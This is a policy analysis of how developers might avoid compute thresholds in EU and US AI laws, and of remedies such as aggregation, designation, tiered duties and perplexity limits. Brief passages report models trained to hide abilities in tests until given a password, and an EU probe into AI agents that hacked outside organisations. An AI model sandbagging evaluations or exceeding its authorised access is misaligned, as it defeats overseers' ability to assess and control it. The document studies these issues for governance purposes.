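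The larger obstacle is the error in each estimate. Before McCandlish's statement, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He then cut the guess to about a quarter of that, because he now assumes half as much chip time and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the operations a chip performs in that time. A few days before the disclosure, Sacks put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Erben and colleagues found that even with good data, two standard methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

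Suppose that about two-thirds of outside estimates of training compute are within a factor of two of the truth, and that they are as likely to be too high as too low. If a developer stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the European line of 10^25, outsiders have a 47 percent chance of placing the model above the line. They have only about a 5 percent chance of placing it in the 10 percent step just below the line, where a researcher would look for it.

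This much error would hide avoidance even if every developer practiced it. In the widest zone from the earlier table, a developer whose plan is up to 37 percent over the line prefers to stop short. If 33 models were spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^26, about five would be in that zone. If all five developers cut back from about 1.17 × 10^25, the middle of the zone, to 9.5 × 10^24, the number of models that appear to be below the line would rise by 0.6 on average. If models are as common just below the line as above it, about ten would be within a factor of two below it without any avoidance, and chance could easily change that number by three. The absence of a visible cluster in public estimates is therefore very weak evidence that developers are not avoiding the line.

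Outsiders' estimates can also make models appear to cluster just below the line when they do not. Nesov reduced his guess for Opus to about 7.5 × 10^25 because McCandlish had said that most Claude models were below 10^26. If other forecasters adjust their figures in the same way, many models will move from above the line to slightly below it in public databases. A researcher who then ran a bunching test would find an excess of models just below 10^26, even if Anthropic had trained some of them with 2 × 10^25.

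The test is much more useful with the developers' own compute totals, even with so few models. If every developer avoided the 37 percent zone above 10^25, the zone would be empty. About five models would otherwise be expected there, so it would be empty by chance only about once in 90 cases. The European Commission's AI Office could run this test, because it can ask developers of general-purpose models for their training compute. Developers may report estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, but that matters less here because the reported figure is the one a developer would be trying to keep below the line.

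Officials would still have to allow for developers' preference for round numbers, for example by looking for the same pattern around 10^24, where no legal duty begins. More limited avoidance would also be hard to detect. If the only developers who cut back were those who would otherwise have exceeded the line by 10 percent or less, about 1.4 models would be missing from that range, and a range that small would be empty by chance about a quarter of the time.

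### Powerful models below the line without gaming

A threshold can stop covering powerful models even if no developer tries to avoid it. LawAI warned of this before SB 53 became law, in comments on a draft report by California's expert group. It listed more efficient algorithms, distillation and inference scaling among the reasons models below a threshold may come to deserve coverage. Developers have commercial reasons to pursue all three.

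Nesov's guesses about Anthropic's largest models show how quickly better training methods could bring equally capable models below the threshold. He considers a case in which the company's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he thinks that training methods which became available later in 2026 may be worth about three times as much compute. A rival using those methods could then match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP. A further 10 percent improvement would reduce that to about 9 × 10^25, which would put the rival's model outside California's definition of a frontier model while Fable 5.0 stayed inside it. Because the two models would be equally capable, they would be roughly equally dangerous if misused.

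A prosecutor who searched the rival developer's records for a plan to escape the law would find only that its engineers were trying to save money. A ban on deliberate avoidance would not apply to the rival, and stricter counting of operations would not bring it under the rules either, because it actually used fewer of them.

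## Counting rules, aggregation and official designation

Legislators who want to keep a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations can still make it harder to avoid. They can require developers to add related computing together and to give notice before a training run. They can also let officials ignore artificial arrangements, check developers' figures or bring individual models under the law. Most of these tools work against companies that split up or hide their computing. Only the power to bring individual models under the law can reach a company whose engineers have learned to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

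### Adding related computing together

An aggregation rule specifies whose computing and which training runs count toward the total. If one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and a sister company continues the training with another 5 × 10^24, the total for the model is 1.2 × 10^25, even though neither company used 10^25. The EU's AI Act counts computing per model, so the total is the same however many companies contributed. A provider's later work on its own model also counts, so the provider can't restart the count by giving the model a new version number.

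California's SB 53 is harder to apply to joint work because its duties fall on a developer that has itself used enough compute. The law combines affiliates' revenue, but its compute test does not mention affiliates. If two affiliates used 6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations on the same model, each could argue that it was not a frontier developer. New York's law leaves less room for that argument because it treats a group acting in concert as one person. It could also cover independent companies that train a model together.

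California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate limit for later training. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a new covered model, while anything less would have produced a derivative of the old one. A fixed limit is easier to apply than the EU's one-third test, but it gives firms a second limit to avoid. Unless the law adds successive rounds together, a firm could stay under the limit by splitting 4 × 10^25 operations into two equal rounds.

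Counting compute by model also misses products made from several models. A company could train eight specialist models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and send every question to the most suitable one. The product would have taken 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP to build, yet no model in it would cross the European threshold. Adding up all of a company's models would close this gap, but it would also catch a company with forty translation models of 3 × 10^23 FLOP each, or 1.2 × 10^25 in total. A rule could instead add up only models sold as one product, though companies would then have a reason to sell them separately.

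### Ignoring artificial arrangements

Aggregation rules cover only the relationships that legislators thought of in advance. Tax law deals with the rest through general anti-avoidance rules. For example, the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 requires national tax offices to calculate tax as if an arrangement did not exist when one of its main purposes is to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. This applies only if the arrangement also lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

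The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has a narrower rule of this kind. It bars a company from splitting up its services to get under the Act's numeric thresholds, and lets the Commission designate the company anyway. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for compute.

Such a rule could apply to a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the weights for one euro to a company founded by its former employees. That company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and licenses the result back. The model's training compute then totals 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, but the second company has stayed under the one-third limit. The Commission might already be able to argue that the second company worked on the developer's behalf, but an anti-avoidance rule would let it ignore the sale.

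Officials would still have to prove the purpose. Companies seldom write it down, so officials usually infer it by asking what the company would have done without the rule. Here they could point to the price of one euro, or to an earlier booking of enough chips for the whole 1.15 × 10^25. The developer could answer that the other company was better at reinforcement learning. Under the directive's wording, avoidance need only be one of the main purposes, so a minor commercial benefit would not necessarily protect the arrangement from the rule. Relying on inference is easier to justify under an anti-avoidance rule, which mainly restores the duty the company tried to escape, than for structuring cash deposits, which is a crime that can lead to prison.

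Proof of purpose doesn't help against a developer that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations and stops at 9.5 × 10^24. Even if officials have an email from its lawyers explaining why, they cannot count operations that nobody performed. A purpose test would also miss most distillation, because developers have real commercial reasons for it. It could still catch sham sales, artificial splits and relabelled work. Honest companies would also have to keep evidence of why they hired an outside firm to finish a model.

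### Notice before the training run

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the EU procedure for a model above 10^25 FLOP, which starts with a notice the provider must give within two weeks. The two weeks can start when the provider first expects to cross the threshold, so the notice can arrive months before the model exists. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method.

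Early notice makes last-minute adjustment less attractive. If a developer reports a planned run of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP in March and stops at 9.8 × 10^24 in June, the presumption of systemic risk probably no longer applies. But the Commission knows the model exists, how large it was supposed to be and when the plan changed. The developer also saves less by stopping late, because it may already have hired evaluators and started its risk assessment. California's SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state about planned runs.

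The duty is easy to comply with, since developers estimate compute for their own budgets anyway. However, it does not stop a developer from planning for 9.5 × 10^24 from the start. That developer can see how the model turns out, extend the run if the extra capability seems worth the legal duties, and notify the Commission then.

### Arguing a model out

When it notifies the European Commission, a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. The more promising argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can submit test results, or forecast results if training isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises it to also describe the model's design, data and training methods. The evidence must be strong enough to call the presumption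 "manifestly" into question.

The comparison with the most advanced models changes over time. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been near the frontier in 2023, but by late 2026 its provider could point to many stronger ones. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model just above it should have the best chance of succeeding with this argument. A provider can instead accept that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it still poses no systemic risk, but that seems much harder because safeguards do not count as a reason.

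Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it see the file and hear its response. The provider's duties continue until it learns that its argument has succeeded. After that, it must still notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been wrong.

The prospect of a successful rebuttal lowers the expected cost of crossing the threshold, but not by enough to reduce avoidance much. Suppose a developer faces $5 million in duties and can spend $500,000 on an argument with an even chance of saving $4 million of them. Its expected cost falls to $3.5 million. In the earlier notch model, with k at $1 billion, the zone in which the developer prefers to stop short of the threshold then extends to just under 9 percent above it, instead of about 10 percent.

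No successful rebuttal under the AI Act was publicly known as of early December 2026. The Commission has accepted similar arguments under the Digital Markets Act. In February 2024, it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, although both exceeded that law's user thresholds.

### Bringing a model in

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it on these models. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* lists some of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute and the number of registered users. The Annex, as enacted in 2024, also includes test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. It adds another numeric cutoff by presuming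 a large market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Designation under these criteria takes effect when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and objective reasons, and again six months after any refusal. If the Commission designates a model because its provider crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission, the duties apply from when the model met the legal condition. The two starting dates seem fair, because a provider below the threshold could not have known that it had these duties, while one that failed to notify should have.

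The most prominent debate about using this power concerned DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because they performed close to the best American ones. Training V3 used only about a third of the compute set as the European threshold, and the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning model R1 probably brought the total to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the AI Office could designate models based on capability. The firm thought the Commission was very likely to consider designating DeepSeek.

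Almost two years later, the European Commission is not publicly known to have designated DeepSeek or any other model under the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it does not seem to have done so. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

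Timing may explain part of the delay. The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By then R1 will be more than two and a half years old. It is already far behind the best models, which weakens the case for designating it even though the Commission now has more power to act. A successor trained from scratch would count as a new model and need a new decision.

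Designation can also reach cases like DeepSeek that an anti-avoidance rule can't, because it doesn't depend on the developer's purpose. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and strong commercial reasons to economise. Nothing suggests that it was trying to stay below the European threshold, which was more than twice its total compute, so an official looking for a purpose of avoidance would have found none.

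### Checking the figures

All these rules depend on knowing how much compute a developer used. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes how the AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The Commission has also opened a complaint form for the public, another for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

These powers are most useful once officials suspect something. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. That capacity is currently small. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person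 team*).

Those staff also have other work. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Uuk, the Commission asked the two companies about the incidents and their safety practices, not about whether a model is above or below a threshold.

Illinois requires audits only of large developers that the law already covers, so a company that wrongly claims to be below the threshold never hires an auditor. Its employees are better placed to notice that the claim is wrong, because the engineers who ran the cluster know roughly how many chips they used and for how long. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. An engineer who saw a run on 10,000 chips last seven weeks would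 have good reason to doubt a reported total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A cloud company can do the same calculation from its billing records. Ansari classifies 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by readiness, and billing records are among the few already usable. One proposal would have cloud companies count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A warning would only be a reason to ask questions, because a company serving a popular model can use as many chip-hours as one training a new model. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

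*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) concludes that authorities could probably detect a training run split between several cloud companies if those companies reported large jobs to a central body. For privately owned chips, a tamper-resistant counter on the chip would be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting it into enough data centres would take another 4 years. On that estimate, a project that began now would not be finished before 2032.

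### What these tools miss

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for ways companies could get around the AI Act. They use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They sort avoision by whether it targets the Act's scope, its exemptions, or the categories that decide how strict the duties are. Getting under 10^25 FLOP is an example of the last type. The table matches some of their examples with tools that might stop them.

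| Conduct | Target in the Act | Most useful tool | What the tool leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading one training run over many companies or devices | Categories | Aggregation, with cloud records | Devices whose use nobody records |
| Distilling a large model into one below the threshold | Categories | Designation | The Commission has to notice the model and act |
| Making a model look weak in tests | Categories | Independent testing | Abilities that testers fail to bring out |
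| Presenting commercial work as research | Exemptions | A clearer definition of research | Research results that later reach products |
| Keeping the AI abroad and passing on its results through people | Scope | Broad territorial rules | Cases where a person really makes the decision |

The third row is a particular problem for the European procedure, because rebuttal and designation both depend on capability. A developer can "benchmark shop" by reporting only tests on which its model does poorly, or train the model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made language models hide chosen abilities until a user entered a password, and they compare this with the Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions during official tests. Replacing a compute count with a judgement about capability therefore gives developers something else to manipulate. Yew and colleagues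 suggest assessments by independent third parties. The AI Office can now do its own testing, but with 36 people it will not be able to test every model.

Compute rules don't help in the last two rows, because the Commission's counting method doesn't affect a developer outside the Act. Keeping a model in-house may not put a developer outside the Act, however. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

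The open-source exemption spares providers of open models some documentation duties, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk. A provider whose open model crosses the 10^25 threshold therefore loses the exemption and takes on the duties for systemic risk, which gives it a stronger reason than a closed competitor to stay below.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote. They support many of their examples with cases from other laws, so their taxonomy is better evidence of where the Act is vulnerable than of what developers are doing.

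### The cost of discretion

The main objection to anti-avoidance rules and designation is that they bring back the uncertainty a numeric threshold was supposed to remove. A developer planning a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP knows that the run will stay below the European threshold, but doesn't know whether the model will be capable or widely used enough for the Commission to designate it.

For most companies, this uncertainty is small. High-impact capabilities are by definition close to those of the best models, so a university or a firm that fine-tunes small models can still rely on the compute threshold. The few developers that could plausibly match the frontier with less compute can afford legal advice, and their duties would start only after a designation decision. A general anti-avoidance rule would create wider uncertainty, because it could affect any company that buys, sells or shares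 a partly trained model. Limiting the rule to arrangements between companies with close ties would remove much of that uncertainty.

Discretion also exposes the regulator to political pressure. Several American administrations have criticised European technology rules, and in 2025 the Commission's president promised to cut red tape on AI, as Pinsent Masons notes. Officials can say they are applying the law when a model crosses 10^25, but they would have to defend a decision to designate an American or Chinese model below that threshold, and they may prefer to avoid making one.

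That reluctance would weaken designation as a deterrent. A developer that stops just below the threshold saves the full cost of the duties only if the Commission does not designate its model. A 25 percent chance of designation cuts the expected saving by a quarter, but it narrows the zone in which developers prefer to stop short by only about 13 percent, because the zone's width is proportional to the square root of the saving. The chance of designation would have to be 75 percent to halve the zone. No designation is known so far, so a developer deciding today would probably put the chance much closer to zero.

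## Changing the level, the shape or the measure

When developers learn to match a covered model's capabilities with fewer operations, a legislature can change the threshold. It can raise or lower the number, assign different duties to several thresholds, or measure something other than training compute. California's legislators are now considering bills that draw on all three approaches.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

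Recent proposals differ on whether to raise or lower compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues advised the European Commission to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked American legislators to cover large developers' models at 10^25 FLOP or more, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

A legislature that wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise its threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability has to lower it, because developers keep reaching that ability with less compute.

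California is leaning towards the lower figure. In November its government recommended wider incident reporting. The Governor also proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage, and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The state would also be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

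Legislators introduced two bills on 7 December that carry out these recommendations and in places go further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. One, AB 1, would toughen SB 53 and lower its threshold to 10^25. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would also have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Reportable incidents would include losses of control like those of the summer, and developers would have 24 hours to report them. AB 1 therefore addresses both possible reasons OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face.

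Congress could still override the bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

The arithmetic supports David Sacks's objection that a 10^25 threshold would burden small developers more than rich laboratories. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. Spending $5 million on compliance would add more than a third to the cost of the smaller run but less than 4 percent to that of the larger one. EconoTimes reports that Sacks also said the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the compute used for leading models. That gap looks exaggerated, given McCandlish's disclosure about Claude.

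Supporters of a 10^25 threshold can answer the cost objection by making duties depend on the developer's size. Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, so a start-up with a single model just above 10^25 would have no duties. AB 1 would also place some duties on every developer above the threshold, but reserve the strongest for those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. For those developers, a $5 million cost is less than 5 percent of the research budget. Mowshowitz adds that the meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, which would be at a disadvantage under the bills.

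The size condition also reduces avoidance. A company near 10^25 typically has less at stake in one model than a company near 10^26. If k in the notch model is $100 million instead of $1 billion, a $5 million cost gives a company reason to stop short of the threshold when its planned compute is up to 37 percent above it, instead of 10 percent. Exempting small developers removes most of the companies with less at stake. The large developers that remain will usually have at least one model well above 10^25, so they save less by keeping another below it.

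Even the lower proposed threshold would miss some strong models that took relatively little compute to train. DeepSeek's R1 probably took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half that threshold.

### Keeping the number current

California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions is a slow way to update them. The California Department of Technology must consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes. But only the Legislature can change the number. The department accepted public comments for its first report until 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and six months before McCandlish's disclosure.

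The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, would have let a state agency, the Government Operations Agency, set a new compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The old threshold would have applied until it did. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months.

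An agency can act faster than a legislature, but companies then have a reason to lobby it every year. An automatic formula would avoid that. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach a given ability, a threshold that tracks a fixed ability should fall at the same rate:

new threshold = old threshold ÷ g^t

Here t is the number of years since the legislature set the old threshold. The table applies the formula to California's 10^26 threshold, which took effect in January 2026, using the range of efficiency estimates discussed earlier.

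| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Equivalent threshold in January 2027 | Equivalent threshold in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

At the tenfold rate, AB 1's threshold of 10^25 would do little more than restore the coverage that SB 53 had when it took effect. At the threefold rate, it would be lower than needed to restore that coverage, by about a year's progress. No legislature could safely let the formula adjust the threshold automatically, because after two years the highest and lowest results in the table differ by a factor of 625, and the lowest is below even the European Commission's 10^23 line for general-purpose models.

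Officials could re-estimate g each year, but most of the evidence is in developers' own records. A developer that revealed a better training method would help lower the threshold for itself and its rivals, which gives it another reason to keep the method secret.

A moving threshold also affects when developers train, without making their models safer. If the threshold is due to fall in January and existing models stay exempt, a developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations for February will try to finish it in December. If the threshold is due to rise, the developer gains by waiting.

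### Several small steps instead of one large one

In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a law bumpy when a small change in conduct can greatly change the legal result. A person who was slightly negligent may owe millions in damages, while someone who took a little more care owes nothing. Under a smooth law, the result would change gradually. Kolber argues that many laws are bumpier than they should be, because the things they respond to, such as blame and harm, usually vary by degree. His argument applies well to compute thresholds, since no model suddenly becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations.

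Legislators can reduce the jump in compliance cost at a compute threshold by phasing in the duties. If compliance costs $50 million, k is $1 billion and the whole cost begins at 10^25 FLOP, developers planning to use up to 37 percent more compute than the threshold prefer to stop at it. Legislators could instead divide the duties into five packages costing $10 million each, which begin at 10^25, 2 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Or they could make the cost rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, from nothing at 10^25 FLOP to $50 million at 10^26.

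| | One step of $50 million | Five steps of $10 million | Even rise over a tenfold range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that developers trim | Up to 37% above the threshold | Up to 15% above each step | Almost every plan in the range |
| Largest cut in compute | 27% | 13% | About 2% |
| Compliance cost that a developer saves | $50 million | $10 million | About $500,000 |

Splitting the duties leads more developers to trim their runs, but each by less, and the proportional cuts add up to the same total in all three designs. This assumes that developers' plans are spread evenly, with as many between 1 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 as between 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25. More developers trim because the width of each zone depends on the square root of the cost, which makes five small zones together more than twice as wide as one large zone.

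With several smaller steps, a developer gains much less from avoidance. One that stops just below the third step still has the duties of the first two, whereas stopping below a single large step would leave it with none. Developers also lose less profit by limiting compute, because giving up the first few percent reduces profit only slightly. In this example, moving from one step to five cuts their total lost profit by more than half.

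A smooth increase works best for a fee. Many legal duties are all-or-nothing, such as having an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. Legislators can vary other duties by degree, such as how often a developer reports or how many evaluators it must host.

The main objection to more steps is that they are harder to apply, because each one is another place where a developer and a regulator can disagree about the compute count. The European Commission accepts compute estimates with a 30 percent margin of error, which is twice the width of the small zones in the example. But more steps also reduce the effect of an error. A wrong estimate near a single threshold can add or remove $50 million in duties, while with five steps it would usually shift only $10 million.

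Simplicity matters most at the lowest step, where many companies and universities need to be sure the law does not apply to them. Far fewer companies will approach the upper steps, and they can afford lawyers. A legislature could therefore keep one clear threshold at the bottom and add a few steps above it.

California would have roughly that arrangement if it passed both AB 1 and the other December bill, SB 27, which defines its top tier by research spending.

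| Tier | Test | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (AB 1) | A model above 10^25 operations | Basic duties for all developers of frontier models |
| Large frontier developer (AB 1) | Also more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development | The strongest duties in AB 1, including state-assigned evaluators |
| Very large frontier developer (SB 27) | More than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development, and a model above 10^25 | Limits on research computing and on internal use of new models |

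The jump in burden at $1 billion could be far larger than any in the earlier examples, because a developer that crosses that threshold would have to slow its own research as well as pay for compliance.

### Measuring the developer instead of the model

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws should target frontier AI companies instead of individual models. Many of the risks depend on how a company operates, including how it protects its research and uses its models internally. A company also remains covered when it finds a way to train its next model with less compute.

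SB 27 applies part of this idea. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain how it would work in *Analyzing SB 27*. From 1 April 2027, a very large developer could use only a limited share of its computing for frontier research and development. It would also have to wait for a set period before using a new frontier model to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

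The spending test counts compute and staff pay over the previous 12 months. It would cover companies that fall in the lighter tier under California's $500 million revenue test. The laboratory in the earlier example earned $20 million a year but spent $280 million on one training run, which would make it a large developer under AB 1. A leading laboratory could hardly avoid even the $1 billion threshold, because a tenth of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, at its recent rate, would come to about $4 billion a year.

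Research spending shares a weakness that Ball identified in compute, because companies nearer the threshold would like to reduce both costs. They could hire an outside firm to do the research or classify some of it as product engineering. Lifland and colleagues warn that start-ups could use the largest developers' models for AI research without waiting or adding to those developers' totals. The results might then reach those developers.

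Lifland and colleagues are mainly concerned about the bill's remaining compute threshold. The cap and the waiting period cover only models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could train a new model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use it for research immediately, while its larger new models were still in the waiting period. In their view, training methods are probably improving fast enough for such a model to beat larger, older models that have completed a wait of several months.

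Whether they are right depends on how quickly the compute needed to match a given model falls. If it falls tenfold a year, it falls about threefold in six months. A new model trained with just under 10^25 would then match a six-month-old model trained with about 3 × 10^25, but not one trained with 10^26. To match the larger model, the company would need faster progress or a waiting period of about a year. The exemption is still a large gap for a bill meant to slow AI research, and Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising it.

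The cap on research computing can be gamed in a different way. SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a company with several types of chip can assign its work to make the research share look small. For example, a company might have equal numbers of H100s and chips like the H20, which have less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance. If it ran its research agents on the slower chips and measured each chip by its rated speed, research would use half of its chips but account for only 13 percent of its computing. Its researchers would lose less than that figure suggests, because the slower chips still run finished models well.

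Independent checks of the developers' reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator could not audit the figures itself before then.

A law could also use test results, which are closer to what legislators care about than compute or spending. A developer that matched a covered model's results with a tenth of the compute would then have the same duties. But test results have the problems of timing and deliberate underperformance, and a law based only on them would require every developer to run the tests, including the many with no chance of a high score. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers have to run them.

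### How "and" and "or" change the ways out

Most of the newer tests combine two conditions. When a law requires both, as SB 53's heavier tier does, a company can stay outside it by not meeting whichever condition is easier to avoid. If either condition is enough for the law to apply, the company has to avoid both.

A company with $600 million in revenue might plan its first model at 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Getting below $500 million in revenue would mean turning away $100 million in sales, which would cost it $50 million if half of each extra dollar is profit. Getting below 10^26 operations would cost about $4.5 million, with k at $1 billion. The company could therefore escape a test joined by "and" for about $4.5 million, but to escape one joined by "or" it would have to get below both thresholds, at a cost of about $54.5 million.

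Joining these two conditions with "or" makes the rule harder to avoid but covers many more companies. It could include any AI developer with $500 million in sales, even one that trained only small models. Legislators can limit this problem by writing a narrow second condition for a known gap. New York's first RAISE Act did this for distilled models, and the European Commission's power of designation has a similar effect.

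SB 1047 shows how joining two conditions with "and" can also weaken later updates. It would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations meets both conditions. If the price fell below about $1.44, the run would cost less than $100 million and the law would no longer cover it. The effective compute threshold would rise as chips became cheaper. The dollar figure would also have risen with inflation.

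The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million condition would have remained, so a cut to 10^25 would not have covered a model that cost $14 million to train. The cost test used market prices, so a developer with its own chips or a large discount could not have avoided coverage by citing its lower actual cost. But developers assessed the cost themselves, and one close to $100 million might have chosen the lowest reasonable price.

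Legislators can also require a company to meet some of a list of criteria, rather than all of them or any one. The California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the text of a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of a company's size, including its valuation, capital raised, research spending, AI revenue and staff, as well as 10^26 operations. If a law required any three of such measures, a company could not avoid the law just by trimming one training run, and a large retailer would not be covered for high AI revenue alone. But the law would take more work to apply, because officials would have to check several numbers for each company.

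### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers could not avoid such a limit simply by training more efficiently. Pachocki wants them to agree not to cross the limits until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough, and he proposes this as an industry standard, not a law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called more broadly for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

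Perplexity comes directly from the loss in the scaling laws described earlier:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on perplexity is a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

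OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know which ones.

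Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a basis for limits. If a developer finds a way to produce the same pretrained model with a third of the operations, the compute total falls but the model's perplexity stays the same. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a much better guide than compute alone in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

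But different companies' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Two equally good models might each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's window, although it predicts the passage no better.

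Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Each company also tests on its own private code, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

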